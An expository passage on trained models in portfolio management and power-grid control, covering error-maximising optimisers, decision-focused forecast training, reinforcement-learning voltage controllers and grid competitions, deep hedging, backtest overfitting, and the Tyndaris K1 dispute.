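In a portfolio, the optimisation itself can make a forecast error worse. Among the portfolios that Markowitz's mean-variance rule allows, managers often choose the one with the highest expected return per unit of standard deviation. For two assets with equal volatility and correlation ρ, and with returns measured above what cash earns, the weights are

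w₁ ∝ μ₁ − ρμ₂ and w₂ ∝ μ₂ − ρμ₁,

scaled to add up to one. Take ρ = 0.95. If both expected returns are 5%, both expressions equal 0.25 and the money splits evenly. If the forecast for the first asset rises to 5.5%, they become 0.75 and −0.225, and dividing by their sum gives weights of about 143% and −43%. A fund of $100 million would borrow and sell $43 million of the second asset and put $143 million into the first.

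Nobody can estimate expected returns to within half a percentage point. With a volatility of 20% a year, 25 years of data leave a standard error of 4 points. But the two assets move so closely together that buying one and shorting the other appears to earn the extra half-point with little risk, so the optimiser takes a large position in that trade.

Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, objected that optimisers tend to maximise the effect of errors in their inputs. If an asset's return is overestimated, the optimiser gives it more weight. He argued that the result of optimising without constraints can be worse than giving every asset the same weight. He still preferred optimisation to many ad hoc methods, because it combines a fund's objectives with its clients' constraints.

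Michaud's *Comment on: Kritzman* (2019) responds to a 2006 paper in which Mark Kritzman dismissed the criticism about error maximisation as hype. Michaud runs an investment firm and has a professional stake in the argument. The two-asset example partly supports Kritzman. If both assets actually return 5%, the lopsided portfolio also earns 5%, with a standard deviation of 20.6% instead of 19.7%, so strange weights do little harm by themselves. They do more harm if the forecast ranks the assets in the wrong order, because the portfolio then earns 4.8% where an even split would earn 5.25%. And if next month's forecast puts the second asset ahead by the same half-point, the manager has to sell 186% of the fund's value in one asset and buy as much of the other, paying dealing costs on both.

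Constraints limit the damage. A ban on selling borrowed assets changes the weights to 100% and 0%, and a ceiling of 60% on any asset makes them 60% and 40%. Another remedy, robust optimisation, judges each portfolio by the worst returns within a stated range around the estimates. Cornuéjols, Elçi and Patil (2024) use an ellipsoidal range in *Addressing Estimation Errors on Expected Asset Returns through Robust Portfolio Optimization*. They stress that the choice of its centre and shape matters, and someone still has to make that choice.

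### What a readable rule still guarantees

People who favour learned inputs over learned behaviour can argue that the trained model only supplies a number, while the rule and its limits stay readable. The argument holds for limits on the action itself, which apply whatever the model forecasts. A fund with a 5% ceiling never holds more than 5% of a company at purchase, and the street battery's free capacity stays between 0 and 200 kWh.

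Limits on the outcome are weaker, because the rule checks them against the forecast. If the model predicts 36 GW and customers use 40 GW, the dispatch program schedules 4 GW too little, and a reserve of 1.8 GW covers less than half of the gap. The program also checks transmission line limits against the flows it expects, so the actual flows can exceed them. A reviewer could check all of the program's code and find no fault in it.

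In the unconstrained portfolio rule, the forecast entirely decides the action. Let Σ be the table of covariances between the assets. For any set of weights w, the forecast μ = Σw makes the rule select exactly w. (For the weights of 143% and −43%, this gives forecasts in the ratio 1.1 to 1, which is 5.5% to 5%.) A trained model that supplies the expected returns can therefore make the written rule buy any portfolio. An assessor can read the objective, but it rules out no portfolio, so any guarantee has to come from the constraints.

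Forecasts have an advantage over learned actions because people can check them. Operators can compare a demand forecast with actual demand every half-hour, 17,520 times a year, and NESO publishes the forecast's worst days and their causes. They can't check a battery's charging rate in the same way, because no meter records what the rate should have been. A control engineer can also compare a solar forecast with the satellite picture and decide not to believe the forecast.

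### Training the forecast on the cost of the decision

Forecasters usually train a model to make its errors small and leave the decision to the optimiser. But some errors change the decision and others do not. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training the model on what its errors cost. Let c be the true costs, ĉ the forecast, S the set of decisions that the constraints allow, w*(ĉ) the decision in S that looks cheapest under the forecast, and z*(c) the lowest cost that was really possible. Their loss, usually called the SPO loss, is

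ℓ(ĉ, c) = cᵀw*(ĉ) − z*(c),

the true cost of the chosen decision minus the cost of the best one.

Suppose an operator has to run one of two plants. Plant A costs $50 per MWh, and plant B will turn out to cost $48. A forecast of $51 for B is only $3 out, but it leads the operator to choose A and lose $2 per MWh. A forecast of $30 is $18 out but leads to the right choice, so its loss is zero. Ordinary training would penalise the forecast of $30 much more heavily.

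This loss is hard to train on. It stays at $2 while the forecast for B falls from $60 to just above $50 and then drops suddenly to zero, so a small change in the forecast usually gives the training program no hint of which way to go. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a substitute, SPO+:

ℓ₊(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of (cᵀw − 2ĉᵀw) + 2ĉᵀw*(c) − z*(c).

For the two plants, with A's forecast correct, this is twice the amount by which the forecast for B exceeds $49, and zero below that. The loss now falls steadily as the forecast for B moves towards a value that gives the right decision. They proved that, under mild conditions, minimising SPO+ also minimises the original loss if there is enough data.

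In their experiments the method helped most when the model was too simple for the relation it had to learn, which makes sense because such a model will make errors somewhere and can learn to make them where they do little harm. *Artificial Intelligence for Operations Research* (2024) makes the broader claim that the literature has shown this kind of training to beat the two-stage approach, but *The intersection of machine learning with forecasting and optimisation* (2022) points out that the original experiments covered only shortest-path and portfolio problems.

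Formally, the system is still a written rule with a learned input, u = k(x, f(w)), and every decision still satisfies the rule's constraints. But training now adjusts f to improve the actions that follow from its forecasts, much as reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to increase its reward. If the model predicts $30 for a plant that costs $48, an engineer can't tell from that error whether the model is broken or doing what its developers trained it to do. Comparing forecasts with outcomes, the main check on a learned input, is therefore no longer enough to judge the model.

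Simple models partly make up for this, because a person can trace how they turn weather data into a cost estimate, though the estimate may still be poor. Elmachtoub, Liang and McNellis (2020), in *Decision Trees for Decision-Making under the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, applied the same loss to decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) makes a similar case for linear regression.

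The model also becomes tied to the rule it was trained with. If a utility builds a new power line, an ordinary demand forecast stays as accurate, because customers use the same amount of electricity. A forecast trained through the old dispatch problem is most accurate where the old line limits made errors expensive, and the new line may change where errors are expensive. Engineers therefore have to test the model and the rule together, and again whenever either one changes.

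## Grid controllers that learn their own actions, from 2016

A forecasting model trained on the cost of the resulting decisions still needs a hand-written optimiser to choose the action. From 2016, engineers also let trained models choose settings, first in data-centre cooling plants and then in experiments on power grids. Most of the grid experiments used reinforcement learning, and nearly all took place in simulation.

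### Grid control as a reinforcement-learning problem

Engineers have to define what the controller observes, what it may do and how many points each result earns, and they need a simulator to calculate the results. In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this for a standard test grid with 14 nodes and five generators. Their program, or agent, observed the power in every line and transformer and the voltage and phase angle at every node. The phase angle is the timing of a node's alternating voltage relative to the others. The agent acted by choosing a voltage set point for each generator from five values between 0.95 and 1.05, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations.

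In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (Thayer and Overbye, 2020), an action earned 100 points if it brought every voltage between 0.95 and 1.05. It lost 50 if any voltage stayed outside that range, or 100 if any was below 0.8 or above 1.25. The agent's score was the average over its actions, so an agent that corrected the voltages on the first attempt scored 100, and one that needed a second attempt scored 25.

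Training starts from one operating condition, such as a random level of demand with one line out of service. A neural network reads the observations and estimates how many points each of the 3,125 combinations will lead to. The program usually tries the combination with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one in case the estimates are wrong. The simulator solves the power-flow equations with the new set points and returns the voltages and the reward. The program then corrects its estimate:

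Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the estimate for action a in condition s, r is the reward, s′ is the condition that results, and α sets the size of the correction. The maximum is over the actions a′ available next. Suppose the estimate was 20, the action earned a reward of −50 because it left one voltage too high, and the best next action has an estimate of 100. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the bracket is −50 + 99 − 20 = 29, and the estimate rises to 22.9. The agent of Diao and colleagues needed two actions to correct the voltages in its eighth training episode, but only one by the 5,000th.

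Transmission operators can also change the layout of the network. Power divides between parallel paths according to their impedance, their opposition to alternating current. A path with a third of the impedance of its neighbour carries 75 MW of a 100 MW flow. If its limit is 70 MW, an operator may be able to change the connections inside a substation to make the path longer, which raises its impedance. At half the impedance of its neighbour, it would carry 67 MW. No power station has to change its output, so the action costs almost nothing, but a large network has too many possible layouts for anyone to try them all.

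An untrained agent tries many bad actions, which rules out training on a live grid. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) gives this as the reason for building a simulator. An agent trained in a simulator can learn only about events the simulator includes. Diao and colleagues' simulator calculates voltages after the grid has settled, so their agent would never have trained on anything like the Iberian cascade, which unfolded within seconds.

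### What a voltage reward can leave out

Many transformers have a tap changer, a mechanical switch that adjusts the output voltage in steps. Each movement wears the switch, so operators prefer to correct the voltage with as few movements as possible. An agent whose reward depends only on the voltages has no incentive to limit these movements.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*. Several of them work at ISO New England, which operates the transmission grid of the north-eastern United States. They trained an agent on a synthetic 200-node grid with 17 adjustable transformers, using a reward based only on voltages, and tested it on 10,000 cases. The agent moved the tap changers on all 17 transformers in 2,605 cases and on 16 of them in another 7,223.

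The researchers then added ε points for every transformer the agent did not move. At ε = 3, the same agent never moved more than 11 transformers and usually moved six or fewer. Two other agents trained with the same bonus moved up to 13 and 14.

The designers also have to choose ε. At ε = 3, moving all 17 tap changers loses the agent 51 points. If correcting the voltage earns fewer points than that, the agent scores higher by leaving the voltage wrong whenever the correction requires moving all 17. An operator who knows the equipment would notice a tap changer that moved too often, but the designers have to account for wear, and everything else operators care about, before training begins.

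### Google's data-centre cooling

Within about two years, Google moved the cooling of its data centres from written control rules to a model's recommendations and then to direct control by a model. In 2016, staff applied cooling settings recommended by neural networks trained on operating records. Google reported a 40% reduction in cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Lazic and colleagues criticised this claim in 2018 because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it.

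In 2018 Google let the system apply the trained model's settings directly. The plant's local control software first checked each setting against written safety limits, and staff could return to the old rules at any time.

Lazic and colleagues documented a different controller at Google's data centres more rigorously. It set fan speeds and water flow to cool the air on the server floor. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) explains that the controller first made random changes within safe limits and used the results to fit a linear model of how temperatures respond. At each step it then used the model to calculate the best sequence of actions, applied the first and recalculated. This technique, model predictive control, corrects for some of the model's errors because each calculation starts from new measurements. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data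 Center*, the controller cut costs by 17.9%. That figure is not comparable with the earlier 40%, which measured energy.

Engineers then took the method to other buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes live experiments by Google, DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane at two commercial sites, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. The difficulties included learning from past data, staying within constraints and measuring the savings. Later, a policy trained on recorded data reportedly achieved savings of 14 to 21% in a production data centre. Even so, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms.

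This change is easier to make in a data centre than in a grid, because one company owns the plant, temperatures usually take minutes to become dangerous, and more cooling is a safe response to most problems. Few grid actions are safe in so many situations. For example, charging the street battery at full power lowers the voltage, which helps at noon but makes matters worse in the evening.

### Grid Mind and the trial in Jiangsu

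The 14-node experiment was the first version of Grid Mind, a voltage controller from GEIRI North America, a Californian laboratory working for the State Grid Corporation of China. (GridMind from Argonne National Laboratory is a separate, later system that uses language models.) In *Grid Mind*, Shi and Wang (2019) cited steep swings in demand on the Californian grid and the fast-moving North American blackout of August 2003 as reasons for the work. As a safeguard, the agent would suggest an action with its expected result, and an operator would verify it before anyone carried it out.

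Diao and colleagues tested the agent on 10,000 random conditions with one of four lines disconnected and reported outstanding performance. Thayer and Overbye, who worked at other institutions, reproduced the experiment and checked which actions the agent took. With all lines in service, the agent corrected the voltages in all 5,000 tests but used only two of its 3,125 actions.

The test was easier than it looked. Three generators in the standard 14-node case start with set points above 1.05, so every episode began with voltages that were too high. Varying demand between 80% and 120% of normal never made them too low. Two fixed combinations of set points were enough to correct the voltages, and an engineer could have specified both in advance.

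With one line out, the reproduced agent succeeded in 83.8% of tests. If its first action failed, it sometimes repeated that action until the episode ended, or cycled through the same sequence of actions. Thayer and Overbye changed the program so that the agent could take each action only once per episode. They also built a harder test with wider swings in demand, random set points and a different group of generators running each time.

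For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that finds the node with the worst voltage and adjusts the nearest generator, measuring distance by the impedance of the lines. The rule corrected 40.8% of the episodes that began with a voltage outside the limits. The best learned agent corrected 36.2%, and an agent that acted at random corrected 16.5%. The figures are low partly because many cases probably had no solution. The rule also had a model of the network, which the learned agents did not. It still did better than they did on grids of 200 and 500 nodes, where some learned agents did worse than random.

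State Grid installed a newer version in its Jiangsu company's control centre in November 2019. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes its use on the high-voltage grid of the city of Zhangjiagang. The grid has 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators in five power stations. Choosing among five set points for each generator would give 244 million combinations, so the team used soft actor-critic, an algorithm in which one network outputs the set points as continuous values and others estimate how good they are. Every five minutes the software took a snapshot of the grid from the control centre's system and calculated one set point for each power station.

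The team collected 7,249 snapshots between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020. The agent produced valid settings for all but about 43 of them (99.41%). A voltage was outside its limits in 1,019 snapshots, and the agent's settings corrected 1,014 of these and improved the other five. Across the trial, the settings reduced transmission losses by 3.6% on average.

These results come from power-flow calculations on real snapshots, so they are stronger evidence than a 14-node test but weaker than a record of the agent controlling a grid. They are weaker still because the team made extra copies of the data, shuffled them and then set aside 20% for testing, so most test snapshots probably had a copy in the training set. The software also replaced the agent twice a week with the best of several retrained versions, so an acceptance test would have covered only one version, as with ANNSTLF.

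As printed, the reward formula also penalises a slight overvoltage less than a safe setting with slightly higher losses. A setting that keeps within all limits earns more than 50 points if it reduces losses, but gets a penalty of at least 1 point if it raises them. If voltages leave the permitted band of 0.97 to 1.07, the penalty is a hundredth of the sum of (V − 1.07)(V − 0.97) over the nodes concerned, where V is the voltage as a fraction of its nominal value. For a node at 1.08, that is about 0.00001 points. This matters only where the agent can't find a safe setting that reduces losses, and in Jiangsu it nearly always could.

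Simulations of local networks show that such a trade-off can occur. In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026), agents trained with soft actor-critic reached the lowest losses, but some of the actions they tried during training broke voltage limits. Another version replaced an action with a human-corrected one whenever it predicted a violation, and ended with slightly higher losses.

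Later work in China extended the method to bigger grids. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used operating data from the East China Grid, with 579 generators, to test five agents on 20,000 cases each. Two agents left none of the major connections between areas overloaded, while a third left at least one overloaded in 86 cases. Diao and colleagues reported in 2020 that a closed-loop pilot was underway in Jiangsu, in which an agent's commands would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone.

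### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

The French transmission operator RTE gave outside researchers a common test with its open-source simulator, Grid2Op, in which an agent runs a grid in five-minute steps. According to *RL2Grid* (2025), a later benchmark built on Grid2Op, the simulator limits how much current lines can carry and how fast generators can change output. It also makes an agent wait before reconnecting a line or acting on the same line again.

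The first competition, in 2019, used a 14-node grid with 20 lines, and the organisers judged the agents on ten secret scenarios. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the winners combined Q-learning, the method behind the first Grid Mind, with imitation learning. In imitation learning, a network first copies example decisions. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that learned agents did best and that all the leading entries beat the organisers' simple baselines.

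The 2020 round was much harder. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, describe grids based on a standard 118-node network, with more than 70,000 possible switching actions and 40 adjustable generator outputs. An agent had to keep every customer supplied for a simulated week, or 2,016 steps, and the episode ended as soon as any customer lost power. A line that stayed overloaded for too long disconnected automatically, which could start a cascade.

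On the robustness track, an opponent program disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. On the adaptability track, agents trained on several mixes of power stations and were tested on new ones. Each track had 24 test weeks. An agent scored 0 for matching one that never acted and 80 for keeping the grid running all week, plus up to 20 more for cutting its operating cost.

| | Robustness | Adaptability |
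|---|---|---|
| Winning score | 59.26 | 51.06 |
| Second-best score | 46.89 | 49.32 |
| Test weeks that no agent completed (of 24) | 9 | 7 |
| Top ten teams that used reinforcement learning | 8 | 9 |
| Top ten teams that simulated actions before choosing | 10 | 10 |

For comparison, an agent that completed 15 of the 24 weeks and scored 0 on the rest would average 50. No agent earned any of the 20 points for lower costs.

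A team from the technology company Baidu won both tracks without any background in power systems. It used simple expert systems to cut the possible actions to 1,000. A neural network with a few million parameters then learned to rank them. In the last days of the competition, the team trained the network further with an evolutionary method, which makes random changes to the parameters and keeps those that raise the score. This added about ten points.

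The learned networks worked alongside written rules. Every leading team used such rules, which included doing nothing while no line was near its limit and returning to the original layout when possible. Every team in the top ten also simulated its most promising actions and chose among them by the results. Marot and colleagues write that the teams with learned agents "did not totally trust RL only decisions".

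Other entries suggest how much the learning contributed. Huawei's team, which came second on the robustness track, started with an expert agent that scored 40 to 45. The team trained a network to imitate that agent, improved the network with reinforcement learning and finished with 46.89, a gain of perhaps two to seven points. The runner-up on the adaptability track used no learning. Its program simulated a fixed list of 200 switching actions and came within two points of Baidu.

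Simulating an action before taking it was also more reliable in the competition than it would be in a control room. The agent could not predict future demand or faults with certainty, but its simulation used the same physics as the test. A real operator's model of the network contains errors, so an action that is safe in simulation could still overload a line.

### Rare faults, changed layouts and wrong readings

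The weeks that nobody completed were mostly unusual. On the robustness track, almost all of them fell in winter, when demand was high. On the adaptability track, they all had large shares of renewable power, and one of the mixes was 32% renewable, just outside the 10 to 30% range that the agents had trained on. Some of these weeks may have been impossible for any controller, but we can't tell from a learned agent's failure whether a solution existed.

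Rare faults give an agent little to learn from. If a dangerous fault appears in one training case in 1,000, an agent trained on 20,000 cases meets it about 20 times, and the reward it loses in those cases barely changes its average reward. Designers can make such faults more common in training, as the competition did with its opponent program, and Marot and colleagues found that agents trained against the opponent became more robust. But a person has to write the opponent, and the competition's opponent only disconnected lines.

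The best published results on changed layouts come from Shi and colleagues. They trained an agent on a model of the New England grid, simplified to about 1,200 nodes, with 20 faults that each removed one or two elements. They tested it on ten new faults in 5,000 scenarios, and it corrected every voltage problem with a single action. On the 200-node grid, agents also controlled voltages well after training on a model whose line impedances were wrong by up to 20%, although they reduced losses less. These results are much better than those of the reproduced Grid Mind, probably partly because of the newer algorithm.

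By the earlier calculation for failure-free testing, 5,000 successes give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,670. A controller that made such a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, could still fail about every six days. The result also applies only to faults drawn in the same way as the ten in the test, which the researchers chose for variety and difficulty.

There is less evidence about faulty measurements. The street battery's written rule uses one voltage measurement, but the networks in Jiangsu had 300 to 500 inputs. An error in any of those inputs could change the set points. In *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xie finds that studies often validate their models on limited data or idealised simulations, with too little attention to failed sensors, delayed messages, deliberate manipulation and changed layouts.

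Researchers can look for such weaknesses by training a second agent to attack the system. In *Analyzing Power Grid, ICT, and Market Without Domain Knowledge*, Veith, Balduin and colleagues (2020) proposed agents that search a simulated grid, its communications and its market for combinations of actions that destabilise the grid, including disturbing its measurements. The defending agent has to learn to cope with whatever the attacking agent finds. A weakness found this way is useful evidence, but finding none may only mean that the search was poor.

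Veith's group also tries to make trained policies readable. *Putting smart agents through their paces* (2025), an article in the University of Oldenburg's research magazine *Einblicke*, describes an algorithm that converts a trained policy into an equivalent decision tree. Engineers can then see which sensor thresholds lead to which action, and whether the agent has learned a chance pattern from its training. For a small policy, this could provide much of what a written rule offers, but a tree with thousands of branches would be hard to check.

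### Trials and routine use by 2026

No evidence published up to October 2026 establishes that any transmission grid lets a learned policy act without an operator's approval. Shi and colleagues called practical deployment "nascent" in 2024, and Ergür, Lindberg and Miller (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis*, still describe it as challenging, partly because a controller has to work during rare but critical faults. Veith told Einblicke that field tests on a real grid were "hardly feasible" for now. Xie writes that reinforcement-learning agents "now regulate frequency and voltage in real time", but names no grid where they do so.

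Marot and colleagues, who organised the French competitions, envisaged an assistant that recommends actions to operators, so they were not aiming for full autonomy either. They compared this assistant with Google's cooling system. Requiring approval has its own drawbacks, because operators need time to judge each recommendation and may stop looking closely after accepting hundreds of good ones.

The most direct report of a learned agent issuing commands is Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). It describes a dispatch system, trained by reinforcement learning, that State Grid's Zhejiang company is piloting on a local distribution grid in Xinchang County. According to the report, when solar output surged on 12 June 2026 and power began to flow backwards, the agent ended the reverse flow by issuing commands to stop hydropower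 units and changing the operation of five lines. The report does not mention whether staff approved the commands. It says local use of renewable power was 32% higher during the pilot than a year earlier, but gives no comparison that would separate the agent's effect from changes in weather or equipment.

Chubu Electric Power Grid has routinely used a trained model to help control voltage in Japan's Nagano region since 16 May 2023, according to Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki (2026) in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control*. Growing solar output there had forced tap changers and other devices to operate more often, which threatened to raise maintenance costs. The model reads live data and outputs settings for generators, transformers and reactive-power equipment. Operators control the voltage "with the assistance of AI", a phrase that does not specify whether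 they approve each setting.

Chubu's engineers used an optimisation to calculate the best settings for a year of past grid conditions, then trained the model to reproduce those settings rather than to learn by trial and error. The model's behaviour is still learned, and it may be wrong in conditions unlike those of that year. But the engineers can rerun the optimisation for any past moment and measure how far the model's settings were from the calculated ones.

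## Portfolio systems that learn their own trades, from 2017

Chubu's engineers trained their model to copy calculated settings. The most profitable past trade can also be calculated from past prices, but it puts all the money into whichever asset rose most, and no manager could have known in advance which asset that would be. Researchers therefore trained portfolio policies to maximise the profit the policies' trades would have made after trading costs.

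### From prices to portfolio weights

Jiang, Xu and Liang (2017), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem*, replaced both Markowitz's optimiser and the forecast it needs with one neural network. They objected to forecasting because prices are hard to predict and someone still has to write the step that turns a prediction into a trade. It is also difficult to make a forecasting network account for trading costs. Earlier reinforcement-learning programs had traded directly, but each handled only a single asset.

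The network managed 11 cryptocurrencies on the exchange Poloniex, with Bitcoin serving as cash. Every half-hour it read each coin's highest, lowest and closing prices over the previous 25 hours, divided by the latest closing price. The same small network scored each coin separately, taking into account how much of the fund was already in it. A function called softmax then turned the scores sᵢ into portfolio weights:

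wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three assets give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The weights are always positive and add up to one, so the policy can't borrow or sell short, but it can put nearly everything into one coin.

The reward for each half-hour was the logarithm of the fund's growth after costs:

rₜ = ln(μₜ yₜ · wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ₋₁ holds the weights, yₜ holds each price divided by the previous one (1.02 for a coin that rose 2%), and μₜ is the fraction of the fund left after paying 0.25% commission on every purchase and sale. If the policy moves 40% of the fund from one coin to another, the sale and purchase together cost about 0.2% of the fund, so the new coin has to beat the old one by 0.5% to recover the commission. Logarithms of growth add up over time, so the policy with the highest average reward also ends with the most money.

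Jiang and colleagues assumed that the fund was too small for its orders to move prices, so the training program could replay the same price history with different trades. It could also calculate exactly how a small change in each of the network's parameters would change the reward, so it did not have to try random actions as the grid agents did.

For an earlier version of the network, the researchers had filled in the missing early price history of some coins with invented prices that slowly fell. This unintentionally taught the network to avoid those coins, and it kept avoiding them in later tests while their prices rose strongly. The researchers switched to flat invented prices and redesigned the network to score each coin without any information about which coin it was.

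They tested the new design with backtests, which run a trading strategy on past market data. The table gives the results for the version built on a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in its input. Each test covered 51 days, and the final values are multiples of the starting amount in Bitcoin.

| Backtest | Final value, learned policy | Final value, equal weights | Policy's largest fall from a peak |
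|---|---|---|---|
| September to October 2016 | 29.7 | 0.87 | 22% |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | 8.0 | 1.10 | 22% |
| March to April 2017 | 31.7 | 2.41 | 41% |

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its return above cash divided by its volatility. Converted to annual figures, the ratios in these backtests would be between 8 and 12, while a ratio of 2 sustained for many years would be exceptional. The most likely explanation for such high ratios is that the backtests assumed every order went through at once at the last price. Growing 29.7-fold in a 51-day test, which contains about 2,450 half-hours, means gaining an average of 0.14% per half-hour. If worse prices had cost the fund another 0.14% each half-hour, no profit would have been left. Jiang and colleagues named this assumption, and the assumption that the fund's trades didn't move prices, as the main weakness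 of their work.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework For Financial Portfolio Management* (Li, 2024) reproduced the cryptocurrency results, so a simple coding error is unlikely to explain them. The same method did less well on shares.

### Deep hedging

A bank that has sold an option cares more about avoiding a large loss than about growth. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date, so the bank owes more as the share price rises. The bank hedges, or offsets, this risk by holding some of the shares itself.

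The Black–Scholes formula gives the bank a written rule for how many shares to hold for each share under option, a number called the delta. At a delta of 0.5, the bank holds half a share for every share under option. If the price rises and the delta becomes 0.6, it buys another tenth of a share. The rule assumes that the bank can trade continuously and at no cost. The Whalley–Wilmott rule allows for trading costs by having the bank trade only when its holding is outside a band around the delta.

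Hans Buehler and colleagues proposed training a network to choose the holdings instead, in *Deep Hedging* (2018). The bank's final profit or loss is

PL = −Z + p₀ + Σₜ δₜ(Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ) − C(δ),

where Z is what it owes the option's buyer, p₀ is the price it charged, δₜ is the number of shares it holds, Sₜ is the share price and C(δ) is the cost of all its trades. Training looks for the policy that minimises ρ(PL), where ρ is a convex risk measure. Convexity means that ρ(αX₁ + (1 − α)X₂) ≤ αρ(X₁) + (1 − α)ρ(X₂) for any α between 0 and 1, so a mixture of two positions is never riskier than the average of the two. A common example is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

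Log return and expected shortfall can favour different policies. Suppose policy A gains 2% in 95% of months and loses 20% in the others, while policy B gains 0.8% in 95% of months and loses 2% in the others. The average log return is 0.77% a month for A and 0.66% for B, so training on log return favours A. In the worst 5% of months A loses 20% and B loses 2%, so training on expected shortfall favours B. A policy can also be trained to minimise the average square of PL, which *Deep Quadratic Hedging* (2022) describes as close to its own method. Squaring penalises an unexpected gain as heavily as a loss of the same size.

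Deep hedging does best where the written rule's assumptions fail. In *Hedging Goals* (2021), a trained policy beat delta hedging at fixed intervals when trades had a cost, but did not consistently beat it when trades were free. This is expected, since the delta rule is close to optimal when trading is free.

The policies learn from simulated price paths, so they depend on a model of the market as a grid agent depends on its simulator. According to *Robust Hedging Valuation Adjustment for Deep Hedging Policies under Market Frictions* (2026), later researchers trained policies to tolerate errors in the model's parameters, or to allow for the effect of their own orders on prices. In work from 2023, researchers built a readable no-trade band into the policy. A risk manager can therefore see how far the holding may drift before the policy trades, which is part of what a written rule offers.

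### Why a good backtest is weak evidence

Anyone who tests enough strategies on the same data will find one that looks good. If a strategy has no real advantage over cash, its measured annual Sharpe ratio over T years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√T, which is 0.45 for five years. The best of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 such strategies would have a five-year ratio of about 1.1. At a volatility of 10%, that is a backtested return of 11% a year above cash.

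The usual correction is to require a higher ratio when more strategies have been tested. For a single strategy tested over five years, a ratio of at least 0.74 would occur by luck only 5% of the time. For the best of 100 strategies, that threshold rises to about 1.47. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014), David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado refined this by calculating the best ratio expected from luck alone, then estimating the probability that the strategy's true ratio is higher. Their formula also allows for returns that are lopsided or have more extreme values than a normal distribution. Developers can also hold back part of the data and test the chosen strategy on it once.

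These corrections depend on an honest count of the attempts, which is hard to get. A developer may drop 30 designs after a glance at each, and a held-out period stops being independent once somebody changes the design after seeing the result. Jiang and colleagues sensibly tuned their settings on data from before all three backtests and selected the coins by earlier trading volume, so that later success could not influence the choice. But on the same backtests, the new design ended with five to eight times as much money as their previous network. Because the result depends so strongly on the design, it is hard to judge without knowing how many designs they tried.

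A longer backtest would make a lucky result less likely, but markets change over the longer period. A strategy with a respectable true ratio of 0.5 needs 11 years of data to meet the 5% threshold if it is the only one tested, and 43 years if it is the best of 100. All of these calculations assume that the returns come from one unchanging distribution. Over 43 years, companies disappear, exchanges change their rules, and other traders copy whatever works until it stops being profitable. Ladkin and Littlewood's condition, that future inputs must follow exactly the same distribution as the tested ones, is therefore even harder to meet in a market than on a grid. Grids change too, but their physical properties, such as a transformer's impedance, do not change because a controller has learned to exploit them.

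### Funds that traded real money

The clearest public comparison of AI-run funds with the market is a 2019 Bloomberg story in Financial Advisor. It cites the Eurekahedge AI Hedge Fund Index, which covers funds that use AI in their core strategy. In the three years to 2018, these funds returned less than half as much as the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

The S&P 500 is a hard benchmark for hedge funds to match in a rising market, because many of them deliberately take less market risk. On the other hand, funds usually choose whether to report to a hedge fund index, and failing funds may stop, which can make the index's returns look better than they were. The period also ended too early for the methods described above to have much of a track record.

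The story also quotes Anthony Todd, a co-founder of the investment firm Aspect Capital, who worried that a manager using machine learning might not be able to explain why the fund holds a position. His firm was testing such strategies before using them to invest clients' money.

In 2017 the investment manager Tyndaris agreed to manage money for the company VWM using K1, a "supercomputer" that analysed news and social media to predict market sentiment. The account led to a dispute in the English High Court. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), VWM wanted trading without human intervention, to remove emotion and bias. Tyndaris said it had tested K1 extensively, on past data and live. The law firm Dentons cites media reports that the tests on past data had suggested significant returns.

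Live trading started in December 2017, and VWM's notional investment peaked at $2.5 billion. The account lost about $22 million, including $20 million on 14 February 2018, and VWM demanded that trading stop. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, arguing that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do.

The dispute also raised the question of what K1 controlled. Simmons & Simmons report that investment decisions were to rest solely on K1's signals, and that K1 would also set the stop-losses, the points at which the account sells to limit a loss. The head of the company that developed K1 told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Financial Advisor, that K1 only produced sentiment signals, that Tyndaris decided whether and how to act on them, and that K1 was not designed to set stop-losses. An investor could not have told from a list of trades which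 account was correct. If the developer's was, K1 supplied a learned input, and whoever turned its signals into trades was responsible for much of the system's behaviour.

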